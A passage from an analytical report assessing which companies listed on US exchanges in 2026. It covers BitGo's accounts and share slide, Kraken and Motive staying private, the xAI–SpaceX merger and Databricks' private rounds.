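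EquityZen had the most direct financial interest. Its funds had offered investments in ten of its twelve candidates, and more than 2,700 of its clients had invested, with minimums as low as $5,000. People who buy private shares usually hope to sell them after an IPO, so a list of companies about to go public also helps to market their shares. The list therefore needs checking, but it is still useful because EquityZen gave a separate account of the IPO evidence for each company, often with dates, which is more than The Daily Upside did.

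Checking turns up problems. EquityZen reported that seven companies from its 2025 list had gone public that year, including Klarna and CoreWeave, but not how many companies were on the list, so its success rate can't be calculated from that figure. The entry for Consensys names the same five "other notable investors", in the same order, as the entry for Cohesity, which looks like a copying error. Animoca Brands, a blockchain gaming company, planned to reach Nasdaq by merging with Currenc Group, which was already listed there, rather than through an IPO.

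Several of the valuations were old. Investors had last priced Consensys in March 2022 and Animoca in July 2022. A company described in January 2026 as worth $7 billion could therefore have received that valuation almost four years earlier, in a very different crypto market.

EquityZen also ranked the twelve companies by investor interest on its platform. Cerebras came first with a score of 98, followed by Databricks with 97 and Kraken with 95. The two lowest, the crypto custodian BitGo (54) and the automated investment service Wealthfront (53), were the first to list. Of the top three, only Cerebras had listed by early December 2026. Twelve companies are too few to show whether investor interest has predictive value, but it would have been a poor guide to the timing of these listings.

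Counting how many lists a company appears on doesn't help much either. Strava was on at least three of the four lists and was still private in December. The list-makers were reading many of the same press reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### The candidates in December

The table below grades fifteen companies by the strongest evidence available in January. Each valuation is followed by the year or month when investors set it, if known. "Not established" in the last column means the outcome is unknown, not that the company is still private.

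| Company | Business | Private valuation in January | Strongest evidence in January | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitGo | Crypto custody | $1.75bn (2023) | Public prospectus | Listed in January |
| Grayscale | Crypto investment funds | No figure | Public prospectus | Not established |
| Motive | Fleet-management software | $3.3bn (May 2025) | Public prospectus | Private, filing withdrawn in September |
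| Kraken | Crypto exchange | $20bn (November 2025) | Confidential filing, confirmed | Private, IPO delayed to at least the second quarter of 2027 |
| Discord | Chat app | $15bn (2021) | Confidential filing, reported | Not established |
| Strava | Fitness-tracking app | $2.2bn (May 2025) | Confidential filing, reported | Private, no IPO date |
| Verkada | Security cameras | No figure | A filing, talks with bankers or a notice to staff | Not established |
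| Crusoe | AI data centres | No figure | A filing, talks with bankers or a notice to staff | Not established |
| Cerebras | AI chips | $8.1bn (September 2025) | Chief executive's statement, after a withdrawn filing | Listed |
| Databricks | Data and AI software | Over $130bn | Outsiders' opinion | Private |
| xAI | AI models | No figure | Outsiders' opinion | Merged with SpaceX |
| Stripe | Payments | $90bn to $120bn (estimate) | Outsiders' opinion | Not established |
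| Canva | Design software | No figure | Outsiders' opinion | Not established |
| Revolut | Digital bank | No figure | Outsiders' opinion | Not established |
| Ripple | Blockchain payments | No figure | Outsiders' opinion | Not established |

Two of the seven companies with known outcomes (29%) had listed. Each grade contains very few of these seven. The last column below gives the possible range for each share when companies with unknown outcomes are included. The lower figure assumes that none of them listed, and the higher figure assumes that all of them did.

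| Evidence in January | Companies | Outcome known | Listed | Share of known outcomes | Possible share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public prospectus | 3 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 33% to 67% |
| Confirmed confidential filing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Reported confidential filing | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 50% |
| A filing, talks with bankers or a notice to staff | 2 | 0 | 0 | None | 0% to 100% |
| Executive's statement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
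| Outsiders' opinion | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 67% |
| All | 15 | 7 | 2 | 29% | 13% to 67% |

These figures overrate executives' statements as evidence. The statements rank highest, but their row contains only one company, Cerebras, which was better prepared than its grade suggested. Cerebras had already drafted a prospectus, and its chief executive had said that the company would file again with newer figures. A company that withdraws a filing keeps most of the work, so one that promises to refile probably belongs nearer to the confidential filers than to companies whose executives have only talked.

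The sample is also skewed towards companies that journalists like to write about. A fairer test would be to check how many of the companies with a public filing on one date, such as those in Renaissance Capital's December 2025 count, had listed a year later, although most of those offerings would be tiny.

Among the fifteen, strong evidence did not guarantee a listing. Motive, Kraken and Strava were among the better-documented candidates in January but were still private in December. Wealthfront, which had much the same evidence a few months earlier, did list.

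### Wealthfront: a filing that led to a listing

Wealthfront invests its customers' money automatically and charges low fees. It managed about $90 billion in late 2025. Its owners had earlier tried to sell the company to the Swiss bank UBS for $1.4 billion, but that deal ended in 2022.

Wealthfront filed confidentially for a US listing in June 2025 and publicly in September. The public filing showed that revenue had grown 43%, from $216.7 million in the 2023 financial year to $308.9 million in 2024. The company had also chosen Nasdaq and the ticker WLTH. It began trading in December 2025, despite the autumn's government shutdown, so its place on EquityZen's list for 2026 was out of date before the year started.

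Wealthfront in October and Motive in December looked equally likely to go public, since each had public accounts, a chosen exchange and a ticker. But according to EquityZen, Wealthfront had last raised a private round in 2022, while Motive had raised money in both May and July 2025. Those recent rounds may have been a sign that Motive was the more likely of the two to find private money and stay private. Two companies are too few to prove this, but recent private funding is easy to look up and seems worth checking.

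### Kraken: a filing that did not

The crypto exchange Kraken has repeatedly planned to go public since 2021. *Every Kraken IPO plan has failed* (Wise, 2026), published by the crypto news site Protos, lists the successive target dates.

In April 2021 Jesse Powell, then Kraken's chief executive, said the company was looking at going public "sometime next year". By June he was reconsidering a direct listing after watching the rival exchange Coinbase's debut, and was talking about the second half of 2022. In September 2022 the incoming chief executive, Dave Ripley, had nothing specific to share. None of these executives' statements led to a listing.

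The evidence that Kraken would go public grew stronger from mid-2024. Bloomberg reported in June 2024 that Kraken was in talks about a last private round before an IPO, and in March 2025 that it was preparing to list in the first quarter of 2026. In November 2025 Kraken's parent company, Payward, announced that it had submitted a draft Form S-1 and expected to make the offering after SEC review. Reuters repeated the first-quarter date, which was realistic because a review of eight to 12 weeks would have ended in early 2026. Also in November, investors led by Citadel Securities put money into Kraken at a valuation of $20 billion, up from $15 billion that summer.

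In January Kraken looked like a strong candidate to list in the first quarter. The date was less reliable than the filing, because the company had confirmed the filing itself, while the date came from press reports, the earliest of them published eight months before the filing. A draft S-1 does not oblige a company to sell shares by a certain month.

In March 2026 the crypto news site CoinDesk reported that Payward had put the IPO on hold because of difficult market conditions. Reuters could not verify the report. In April Arjun Sethi, Kraken's co-chief executive, confirmed that the company had filed for an IPO, but gave no new date. The filing was compatible with a freeze, because a company can leave a draft with the SEC for as long as it likes while it waits for better prices. On 5 May Sethi told a conference that Kraken was "about 80% ready" and also said, "We're ready." Less than two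 weeks later Bloomberg reported that the IPO might slip to 2027, and on 2 September CoinDesk put it in the second quarter of 2027 at the earliest.

That is more than four years after Powell's first target. Wise treats the whole history as one long failure, which describes the dates fairly but slightly understates the filing's importance. The early plans were only talk, but after November 2025 Kraken had a draft prospectus under review and could have moved quickly if crypto markets had been stronger. Someone assessing Kraken in December 2026 should still give the filing more weight than anything Powell said in 2021, and the new date very little weight.

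### Motive and Strava: private money instead

On 10 September 2026, Motive withdrew its prospectus rather than wait for a better market, and announced more than $1.3 billion of growth financing from a fund run by the investment firm General Catalyst. That was about two-fifths of investors' valuation of the company in May 2025. Its chief executive, Shoaib Makani, said that Motive could now operate privately "but with the resources to invest aggressively".

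Motive said it had just had its strongest quarter. Annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, had passed $600 million and was growing by 30% a year. The company chose these figures for an announcement, so they are not neutral, but they don't suggest that it had to withdraw because its business was failing. Dina reports that Motive still considered itself well placed to list. That puts it back in the executive's-statement grade, although, like Cerebras, it already has a prospectus it can update.

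On 2 December 2026 Strava announced a valuation of $3.2 billion and more than 250 million registered users. The valuation came from investors buying shares from employees, at a price that valued the company $1 billion, or 45%, higher than its 2025 round (Carveth, 2026, *Strava Valued at $3.2 Billion as Users Pass 250 Million*). The sale would not have paid for an expansion like Motive's, but it gave staff some of what they would have hoped to get from an IPO.

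The IPO still had no date, and *Who Owns Strava, The Fitness Tracking App?* (Loynds, 2026) described the company as privately owned on 5 December. The share sale gives Strava less reason to hurry and sets a higher price for a future IPO to beat, but it doesn't show that the company has dropped its plans.

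## The first listing of the year: BitGo

The crypto custodian BitGo went public three weeks into January 2026, while Motive, Kraken and Strava stayed private. Reporters treated its debut as a sign of what the year would bring, and the shares have now traded long enough to check whether they were right. BitGo's accounts also show how much a headline revenue figure can mislead.

### What a custodian does

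Anyone with the secret key to a crypto holding can move the coins, and an owner who loses the key loses the coins for good. So funds, exchanges and companies pay custodians such as BitGo to look after their keys. BitGo started in 2013 with wallets that need two of three keys for any transfer, so a thief with one key can't take anything. It also runs trust companies that keep clients' keys offline and their coins in separate accounts, which should protect the coins from BitGo's creditors if BitGo fails. In December 2025 its main trust company became a federally supervised national trust bank.

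According to its prospectus, BitGo had about $104 billion of assets on its platform at the end of September 2025 and more than 4,900 clients. Those assets essentially belong to the clients, so the total indicates very little about what BitGo itself is worth.

Clients often come to BitGo for custody first, and it then sells them other services. It buys and sells coins for them and lends against their holdings. It also arranges staking, in which owners commit coins to help run a blockchain and receive rewards in return. Since 2025 it has run stablecoins (digital tokens with a fixed value, usually one dollar) for other companies. It invests the reserves behind the tokens and collects the interest.

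### Sixteen billion dollars of revenue, $199 million to run the company

BitGo's 2024 revenue was $3.08 billion, which press reports described as "above $3 billion". In its prospectus, the company estimated 2025 revenue at about $16 billion. An investor who saw only those figures might have thought BitGo very cheap at a $2 billion valuation.

The figures are so large because of an accounting rule. When a client buys $1 million of bitcoin through BitGo, BitGo acts as the seller, so it records the whole $1 million as revenue and the price it paid for the bitcoin as a cost. At its average 2025 margin of 0.21%, it keeps about $2,100. A broker that matched the client with another seller would record only the $2,100 as revenue. BitGo also records staking rewards and stablecoin interest in full, then deducts what it passes on.

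The table separates the two using the audited 2025 results that BitGo (2026) published in March. The split between digital asset sales and interest income is approximate.

| 2025, $ million | Revenue | Direct costs | Left for BitGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital asset sales | 15,577.4 | 15,544.5 | 32.9 |
| Staking | 385.0 | 344.5 | 40.5 |
| Stablecoin services | 66.7 | 64.0 | 2.7 |
| Subscriptions and services | 121.5 | None | 121.5 |
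| Interest income | 1.5 | None | 1.5 |
| Total | 16,152.1 | 15,953.0 | 199.1 |

Digital asset sales made up 96% of revenue but only 17% of what was left after direct costs. Subscriptions and services, which include the custody fees, were less than 1% of revenue but 61% of what was left. Measured by the amount left after direct costs, BitGo is a much smaller company than it is by revenue, and its growth was slower, though still fast. Revenue was more than five times its 2024 level, while the amount left rose by 52%, from $130.6 million.

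Net income is also a poor measure of the business, because BitGo owns bitcoin and counts changes in the bitcoin's value as gains or losses.

| Year | Operating result | Net income |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | -$74.3m | $4,605.1m |
| 2023 | -$36.6m | -$2.1m |
| 2024 | -$7.0m | $156.6m |
| 2025 | $4.1m | -$14.8m |

BitGo's operating result and net income had opposite signs in three of the four years. Its $4.6 billion profit in 2022 came from gains on digital assets, while its operations lost money.

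The latest net income in the summary of BitGo's January prospectus was a profit of $35.3 million for the first nine months of 2025. BitGo added full-year estimates of operating profit, but did not include net income. The audited accounts, published on 26 March, nine weeks after the IPO, showed a fourth-quarter net loss of $50.0 million, mostly because bitcoin had fallen. That left BitGo with a net loss for the year. A careful reader could have anticipated this, since the bitcoin price was public and the prospectus disclosed the bitcoin holding, but I suspect few people buying on the first morning did the calculation.

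### Above the range on Wednesday, below it by Friday

When BitGo filed publicly in September 2025, Renaissance Capital's *Digital asset custody and lending platform BitGo Holdings files* (2025) estimated that it could raise up to $300 million. On 21 January, BitGo set its offer price at $18 a share, above the marketed range of $15 to $17, and it raised $212.8 million.

Investors bought 11,821,595 shares, or about 10% of the company. BitGo issued 93% of them and raised $198.5 million before fees, while existing holders sold the rest for $14.3 million, so most of the money went to the business. The buyers got little say in running the company because Mike Belshe, the co-founder and chief executive, kept 55.4% of the votes with 7.7% of the shares.

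At $18 each, BitGo's 115.6 million shares were worth a total of $2.08 billion. That was 13% of its 2025 revenue, but more than ten times the $199.1 million left after direct costs.

BitGo's stock opened at $22.43 on 22 January, which valued the company at $2.59 billion. It reached $24.50, then fell for the rest of the day. Fortune published Garcia's *BitGo shares enjoy modest pop on first trading day* (2026) two minutes before the market closed, when the price was nearer $20. Most reports gave a closing price of $18.49. Bloomberg's *Crypto Firm BitGo Pares Gains in Debut After $212.8 Million IPO* (2026) gave $18.69, probably because it appeared within minutes of the close and used an earlier trade.

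The price fell by more than a fifth the next day, the second and last trading day of BitGo's first week as a listed company. Architect Partners' *Crypto Public Companies Snapshot* (2026) recorded it at $14.50, below the bottom of the marketing range.

| Date | Price | Against the $18 offer | Against the $24.50 high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 January, open | $22.43 | +24.6% | -8.4% |
| 22 January, close | $18.49 | +2.7% | -24.5% |
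| 23 January | $14.50 | -19.4% | -40.8% |
| 12 August, close | $4.99 | -72.3% | -79.6% |
| 19 August, close | $6.25 | -65.3% | -74.5% |

An investor who bought 100 shares at the $18 offer price had lost $350 by the end of that week, while one who bought 100 at the first-day high of $24.50 had lost $1,000. The second investor is more likely to have been a member of the public, since few ordinary investors get shares at the offer price.

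BitGo's last private investors were also losing money on paper. The preferred stock on its balance sheet suggests they had paid about $16 a share, so they were up 12% at the IPO price but down almost 10% at the price on 23 January.

### The results since

BitGo's revenue was well below its late 2025 level in each of the first three quarters of 2026. In the first quarter, the company had revenue of $3.77 billion, down 39% from the fourth quarter of 2025, and $49.0 million left after direct costs, down 18% (BitGo, 2026).

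Revenue recovered to about $4.3 billion in the second quarter, then dropped to $2.85 billion in the third. Park (2026) reports in *BitGo revenue falls 51% in Q3 as trading slows* that BitGo had $37.3 million left after direct costs that quarter, 32% less than a year earlier. BitGo lost $19.2 million on its operations, but its net income almost doubled to $44.1 million because the coins it owned gained $71.5 million in value.

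Trading was BitGo's weak point. According to *What BTGO (BTGO) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Kearing, 2026), BitGo kept about $4.2 million from $2.7 billion of digital asset sales, a margin of 0.15%, down from 0.20% a year earlier. Belshe said that about two-thirds of the clients who had traded in the second quarter traded less in the third. But they mostly kept their coins with BitGo, and assets on the platform were above $83 billion at the end of September, slightly more than at the end of 2025. Steady custody and lower revenue from the services sold on top of it are roughly what one would expect when crypto investors lose interest in trading.

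BitGo has cut costs and in August bought the institutional trading business of NYDIG, a bitcoin financial firm. Belshe expects the purchase to contribute significantly in 2027, but it also makes BitGo more dependent on trading. In June a law firm advertised a class action for people who had bought BitGo shares. Such suits are common after a steep fall in a share price and are poor evidence that a company did anything wrong.

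### Bitcoin, the valuation or the market

Bitcoin had fallen from a peak of about $126,000 in October 2025 to near $90,000 in the week of the IPO. Kim (2026), in *BitGo NYSE Debut*, linked the weak first-day close to caution after that drop. Lower coin prices hurt BitGo because clients trade less, staking rewards are worth less and its own bitcoin loses value. But investors already knew about the drop when they agreed to pay $18 on Wednesday, so it doesn't explain well why the shares fell more than 20% on Friday.

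The wider market also doesn't fully explain the fall. Bloomingbit's *BitGo volatility widens after first-day IPO surge* cites experts who pointed to weak returns from recent IPOs, especially mid-sized ones. Such returns would make investors quick to sell a new stock. A general retreat from crypto should have hit listed crypto companies about equally, but most of the others held up better than BitGo on 23 January. At least part of the fall was therefore specific to BitGo.

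The remaining explanation, the valuation, is stronger. Buyers at $18 were paying around 500 times BitGo's 2025 operating profit. Its margin on digital asset sales had fallen from 0.47% to 0.21% in a year. The prospectus also disclosed material weaknesses in BitGo's financial controls and a charge to compensate a customer for a wrongly processed transaction, both of which reflect poorly on a company that sells safekeeping. None of this was new on Friday either, but the offer price was based on investors' orders, and there are reasons to doubt that those orders reflected what investors thought the shares were worth.

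Bloomberg reported that the offering was about 13 times oversubscribed. Taken literally, that means investors asked for about 154 million shares, a third more than BitGo had in total. But investors who expect to receive only a fraction of their order have reason to ask for more than they want, and some plan to sell on the first day. If even a small part of those orders had come from people who wanted to own BitGo at $18, the price should not have dropped to $14.50 within two days. The most likely explanation for the first week is that padded orders supported a price at least a dollar too high, and early sellers then found few buyers.

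Gemini, a crypto exchange that listed in September 2025, had started trading in much the same way. It priced at $28, above a range of $24 to $26, rose for two days and then fell back to the range. BitGo's shares kept falling, although Architect Partners had thought it reasonable to expect them to stabilise too.

Bitcoin's fall explains more of that longer decline. At the end of September, BitGo's 2,399 bitcoin were worth $200.4 million, or about $83,500 each. If its whole third-quarter gain came from those coins, they were worth about $54,000 each at the end of June, 40% less than in the week of the IPO. The true June price was probably somewhat higher, since BitGo also owns other coins. The stock also rose 25% in the week to 19 August, as crypto prices recovered. The end of the usual 180-day lock-up, around 20 July, may have added sellers shortly before the August low.

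Still, a rough calculation suggests that most of the decline came from investors paying less for each dollar BitGo kept after direct costs. Four quarters like the third would leave it with $149 million after those costs, a quarter less than in 2025. At $6.25 a share, using its post-IPO share count, the company was worth about five times that amount. The multiple had been over ten at the offer price, so it fell by more than half.

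### Whether BitGo opened a big year

In a January headline, The Daily Upside described BitGo as the start of a "huge year" for IPOs. Reuters' *BitGo debuts with $2.59 billion valuation as crypto IPO window reopens* (2026) made a narrower claim, about crypto IPOs only. Both claims rest on a single stock, and BitGo held the $2.59 billion valuation for less than a day.

BitGo's debut showed that a crypto company could get through the regulator's review and sell $213 million of shares above its price range with bitcoin well below its peak. It also showed that demand at $18 was weak once the shares were trading. But BitGo's proceeds were about half a percent of what all US IPOs had raised in 2025, and the forecasts for 2026 depended on rocket, AI and software companies. Investors in those companies would be assessing different financial statements and, in several cases, businesses hundreds of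 times BitGo's size.

Even for companies more like BitGo, one debut should change a forecast very little. Suppose, hypothetically, that 75% of IPOs close their first day above the offer price in a strong year and 65% do so in a weak one. An observer who considers both kinds of year equally likely and sees one stock close higher should raise the chance of a strong year from 50% to 54%. If the same percentages applied to second-day prices, BitGo's fall would instead lower the chance from 50% to 42%. The observer would therefore become slightly more optimistic using Thursday's price and slightly less optimistic using Friday's.

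BitGo was the latest in a series of crypto listings with shrinking first-day gains. Circle's shares rose 168% on their first day in June 2025. The crypto exchange Bullish gained 84% in August, Gemini 14% in September and BitGo 2.7% in January 2026. The first three debuts took place before bitcoin peaked in October, so investors were apparently becoming choosier about crypto IPOs while bitcoin was still rising. Four companies are a small sample, and they differ a good deal, but BitGo's first day fits that trend better than it fits a reopening of the IPO market.

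Kraken was well placed to go public if the IPO window had reopened, but it reportedly put its IPO on hold in March. BitGo's falling share price can't have encouraged it, though the slump in crypto trading would explain both the fall and the delay. Ledger, which makes devices for storing crypto keys, was considering a listing at a valuation of more than $4 billion on the day BitGo dropped below its offer price. That valuation was about seven times BitGo's market value in August.

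## Merging or staying private instead: xAI and Databricks

On 2 February 2026, SpaceX acquired the AI company xAI, paying in SpaceX shares. A week later, the data-software company Databricks announced that private investors were putting in about $5 billion. xAI and Databricks had both been on the January lists of IPO candidates, and neither has had its own IPO.

Companies usually go public to raise cash, let employees and early investors sell their shares, or establish a market price for the stock. xAI and Databricks found other ways to do most of this.

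| What an IPO supplies | xAI's substitute | Databricks' substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | SpaceX's money, including its IPO proceeds from June | Private funding rounds and loans |
| A way to sell | SpaceX shares, which trade on Nasdaq | Occasional share purchases that the company arranges |
| A market price | A price for SpaceX as a whole, not for xAI | A price negotiated at each round |

### Why xAI needed more money within months

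xAI makes the chatbot Grok. Elon Musk had run it since 2023, alongside SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla. According to Fortune (2026), xAI bought Musk's social network X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025 for $33 billion in shares. It then raised $20 billion in January 2026, of which Tesla supplied $2 billion. That round put xAI's value near $230 billion, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Merges SpaceX and xAI in Deal Valued at $1.25 Trillion* reports.

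Outsiders first saw how fast xAI was spending when SpaceX published its prospectus in May. The figures below come mainly from a breakdown by Tunguz, a venture capitalist. The AI business consists of xAI and X. The totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.

| SpaceX in 2025, $ billion | Revenue | Operating result | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink (satellite internet) | 11.4 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
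| Space | 4.1 | -0.7 | 3.8 |
| AI | 3.2 | -6.4 | 12.7 |
| Total | 18.7 | -2.6 | 20.7 |

The AI business had an operating loss twice the size of its revenue, and it spent more on equipment and buildings than the other two businesses combined. The pace picked up in the first quarter of 2026, when it had an operating loss of $2.5 billion and capital spending of $7.7 billion, according to Huxiu's *SpaceX公布招股书，目标估值高达2万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of the prospectus. At that rate, the $20 billion from January would have lasted about six months if the whole loss was paid in cash on top of capital spending, or eight months if capital spending was the only cost. The actual time was probably in between, because part of the loss is depreciation on equipment xAI had already paid for.

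xAI could have gone back to private investors, but it would have been asking for another very large sum in the same year. It could also have filed for its own IPO, with a prospectus that showed those losses and no profitable business beside them.

Starlink's $4.4 billion profit would not have covered the AI business's operating loss. The merger helped because SpaceX was preparing an IPO, in which it offered 555.6 million shares at $135 each, or $75 billion in all. The Deep Dive's *Musk Folds xAI Into SpaceX In A $1.25T Deal* (2026) similarly described the deal as a way to get investors in space infrastructure to finance an AI company's spending. The combined company had $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September, up from $24.7 billion at the end of 2025, according to SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026).

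### From xAI shares to Nasdaq

The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, for a combined $1.25 trillion. Most holders received no cash. Each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share. SlashGear's *SpaceX Acquires xAI* puts the xAI share price at $75.46, which implies a SpaceX share price of about $526.59.

Those numbers look odd next to the $135 offer price because SpaceX split each of its shares into five in May. Suppose someone held 1,000 xAI shares:

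1,000 × 0.1433 = 143.3 SpaceX shares, worth $75,460 at the merger price

143.3 × 5 = 716.5 shares after the split

716.5 × $135 = $96,728 at the IPO price

The holder was up 28% on paper in about four months, and xAI hadn't needed to hire an underwriter. In *Why SpaceX acquired xAI*, Asplund describes this way to sell their shares as one of the deal's main benefits for xAI's investors, though they still had to wait for SpaceX's lock-ups to end before they could all sell. Some xAI executives could reportedly take cash instead of shares. Any who did so at the merger price avoided the wait but missed the 28% gain.

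xAI's holders did not get a market price for xAI. The share price reflects rockets, Starlink and AI together, and an investor who wants only the AI business, or everything except the AI business, can't buy that on Nasdaq.

### Whether the deal was fair to SpaceX's shareholders

SpaceX's shareholders went from owning all of a profitable company to owning four-fifths of a larger one that loses money. SpaceX would have reported an operating profit of about $3.8 billion for 2025 without the AI business, but instead had an operating loss of $2.6 billion. According to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), the combined company's net loss was $4.9 billion for 2025 and another $4.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

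Defenders of the merger can point to a contract that makes the AI business look much more valuable than its 2025 accounts do. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029. That is $15 billion a year, nearly five times the AI business's 2025 revenue. The quarterly total of $3.75 billion is more than the business's operating loss in the first quarter, but only about half of its capital spending.

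xAI's need for cash explains the timing of its February 2026 merger with SpaceX much better than the plan to put AI data centres in orbit does. Musk argued that data centres on Earth could not get enough energy "without imposing hardship on communities and the environment", as Philyaw and Curriden (2026) quote him in *Dallas Dealmaker Co-Leads Earth-Shattering $1.25T SpaceX Merger*. SpaceX's *S-1* (2026) adds that reusable rockets and mass-produced satellites would let the company put AI computing into orbit cheaply. But SpaceX didn't have to own xAI to do this, because it launches satellites for paying customers and could have launched xAI's too. It also expects to start deploying the orbital computers in 2028 at the earliest.

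Musk was also chief executive of both companies, and after the merger he held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes. Semafor called the headline valuations "essentially, made up", since neither company's shares traded on an exchange.

That criticism is partly beside the point, because only the ratio between the two valuations matters in an all-share deal. If the companies had valued themselves at $2 trillion and $500 billion, every holder would have ended up with the same share of the combined company. The question is whether SpaceX was really worth four times as much as xAI. If SpaceX was worth $1 trillion but xAI only $150 billion, SpaceX's holders swapped $1 trillion for 80% of $1.15 trillion, or $920 billion, and lost 8%. If xAI was worth $350 billion, they gained 8%.

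Some outside evidence supported the ratio. Recent sales of SpaceX shares had valued the company at about $1 trillion, and a month before the merger, xAI's investors had accepted a valuation only 8% below the merger price. But this evidence was limited, because one of those investors was Tesla, which Musk also runs, and private share sales involve only a small part of a company. If Musk owned a larger fraction of xAI than of SpaceX, a high price for xAI benefited him at the expense of SpaceX's other shareholders.

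Later results can't settle the matter. SpaceX's offer price was 28% above the merger price, but former xAI holders and older SpaceX holders own the same shares and gained equally. Nobody knows what SpaceX would have fetched alone. The accounts also provide little evidence. After an ordinary takeover, the buyer records what it paid and must write the figure down if the business does worse than expected. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), xAI and SpaceX were under common control, so SpaceX restated its past accounts as if the two had already been combined. Under that treatment, the $250 billion price does not normally appear as an asset that auditors would test.

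A complaint about disclosure is easier to check. Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* covers a letter to the SEC from SOC Investment Group, which advises union-linked pension funds. SOC objected that the June filing did not mention that most of xAI's co-founders had left between February and late March. SOC owned no SpaceX shares and had criticised the company before, so it was not neutral. But a buyer of an AI company pays largely for its researchers, and an IPO investor would have wanted to know that many of the most senior ones had left.

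The merger clearly solved xAI's problem. Whether it was good for SpaceX's other shareholders depends on a ratio that nobody independent of Musk has confirmed. People who bought in June at least knew about the merger, and they could have known that Musk had combined his companies before, when Tesla bought SolarCity, which he chaired, and when xAI bought X. SpaceX has since disclosed that it is evaluating a combination with Tesla.

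### Databricks: $21 billion without an IPO

Databricks sells software that companies use to organise and analyse their data and, increasingly, to build AI tools that use it. The company was already generating cash. Unlike xAI, it mainly needed a way for thousands of current and former employees to sell their shares, which they could not easily do even after 13 years.

It has met that need, at least partly, with private funding rounds. The table uses revenue run-rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The last column is the valuation divided by that figure.

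| Date | Equity raised | Valuation | Run-rate | Growth in a year | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $10bn | $62bn | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| September 2025 | $1bn | Over $100bn | Over $4bn | 50% | About 25 |
| December 2025 | Over $4bn | $134bn | Over $4.8bn | Over 55% | 28 |
| February 2026 | About $5bn, including December's | $134bn | Over $5.4bn | Over 65% | 25 |
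| August 2026 | $5bn | $190bn | Over $7bn | Over 80% | 27 |

The first row draws on Fortune (2024) and Fortune (2025), and the second on Bloomberg's *Databricks Raises $1 Billion at a $100 Billion Valuation* (2025). The other rows draw on Databricks' announcements, with Databricks (2025) for December, Databricks (2026) for February, and Databricks (2026) for August. In February, the company also arranged about $2 billion of extra borrowing capacity.

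Since September 2025, investors have paid 25 to 28 times run-rate revenue each time (last column), so nearly all of the increase in valuation came from revenue growth. A multiple of 27 is still high, and investors who pay it are assuming that the growth will continue for years.

The rounds total about $21 billion over 20 months, almost half of what all 202 US IPOs counted by Renaissance Capital raised in 2025.

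Private rounds are a weaker substitute for an IPO when employees want to sell shares. In a company-funded tender offer, new investors buy new shares and the company uses some of the money to buy shares from employees. Databricks' announcements in December and February listed cash for employees among the planned uses of the money but gave no amounts, so outsiders can't tell how many people sold or how much of their holdings they were allowed to sell. Anyone who wants to sell more has to wait for the company to arrange another tender offer.

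The wait also affects early investors. *Databricks Closes $5 Billion Round at $190 Billion* (2026), from the hedge-fund news site HedgeCo, warns fund investors that Databricks now decides when they get their money back, regardless of the terms in the funds' documents.

### "A terrible year to go public"

Ali Ghodsi, Databricks' co-founder and chief executive, had answered "Maybe" when Fortune asked him in December 2025 about an IPO in 2026. On 4 June 2026, about a week before SpaceX was due to start trading, he told Bloomberg that Databricks would go public eventually but that this was "a terrible year" to do it. The Next Web's *Databricks CEO calls 2026 “a terrible year to go public”* (2026) took this mainly as a decision to stay out of the giants' way. His interviews that spring and summer contain a fuller argument:

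1. Databricks burns no cash, so it can choose when to list.
2. Private money will be plentiful, because the giants are about to leave the private market.
3. The public market is unusually hard to read in 2026.
4. It is better to build in private while AI is transforming the industry.

It follows that Databricks can wait and would gain by waiting. The first two premises support only the claim that it can wait, so the claim that it would gain depends on the last two.

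In a CNBC interview in May, transcribed as *Databricks CEO Ali Ghodsi* (2026), Ghodsi stated the first premise bluntly, saying "we don't burn any money at all". Databricks did report positive free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, for the twelve months to December and again for the twelve months to February. In August it instead reported positive "adjusted" free cash flow. This was a weaker claim because a company chooses which items to leave out of adjusted figures, and there are no public accounts to check it against.

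Costs were also rising. *Databricks sales growth tops 80%* (2026), a CNBC report, describes shrinking margins as customers' AI agents used the software more heavily. Databricks probably still didn't need cash, since it had just raised $5 billion. It may have raised that much partly out of caution. Ghodsi said in February that the board had pushed for more fundraising in case enthusiasm for AI faded, according to 许, in *AI数据巨头Databricks寻求新一轮融资，估值剑指1750亿美元，IPO或推迟至明年*. If so, Databricks can choose when to go public partly because it raised money while that was easy.

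Ghodsi gave the second premise when asked whether the giants would crowd out other companies. In the transcript *Databricks CEO* (2026), he argues that private investors will soon have fewer companies to put money into, which leaves "a lot of capital available" for those that remain. The August round supports this prediction. ServerNews' *Databricks привлекла $5 млрд, хотя инвесторы были готовы дать $15 млрд* (2026) reports that investors were willing to put in $15 billion, three times what Databricks took. That figure appears to come from Databricks itself, but the 42% rise in its valuation since February also points to strong demand.

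His explanation for the demand is less certain. Investors were already eager in August, when SpaceX had listed but Anthropic had not. Several of Databricks' backers, including Fidelity and T. Rowe Price, are also large buyers of listed shares, so a giant IPO could draw some of their money away from private companies too.

For the third premise, Ghodsi mentioned the election, the economy, energy and IPOs larger than any company had ever attempted. He concluded, "I think it's better to wait and see" (*Ali Ghodsi on IPO timing*). Determining whether the giants crowded out other companies requires evidence from the whole market, but we can check here whether public investors were offering a poor price for companies like Databricks.

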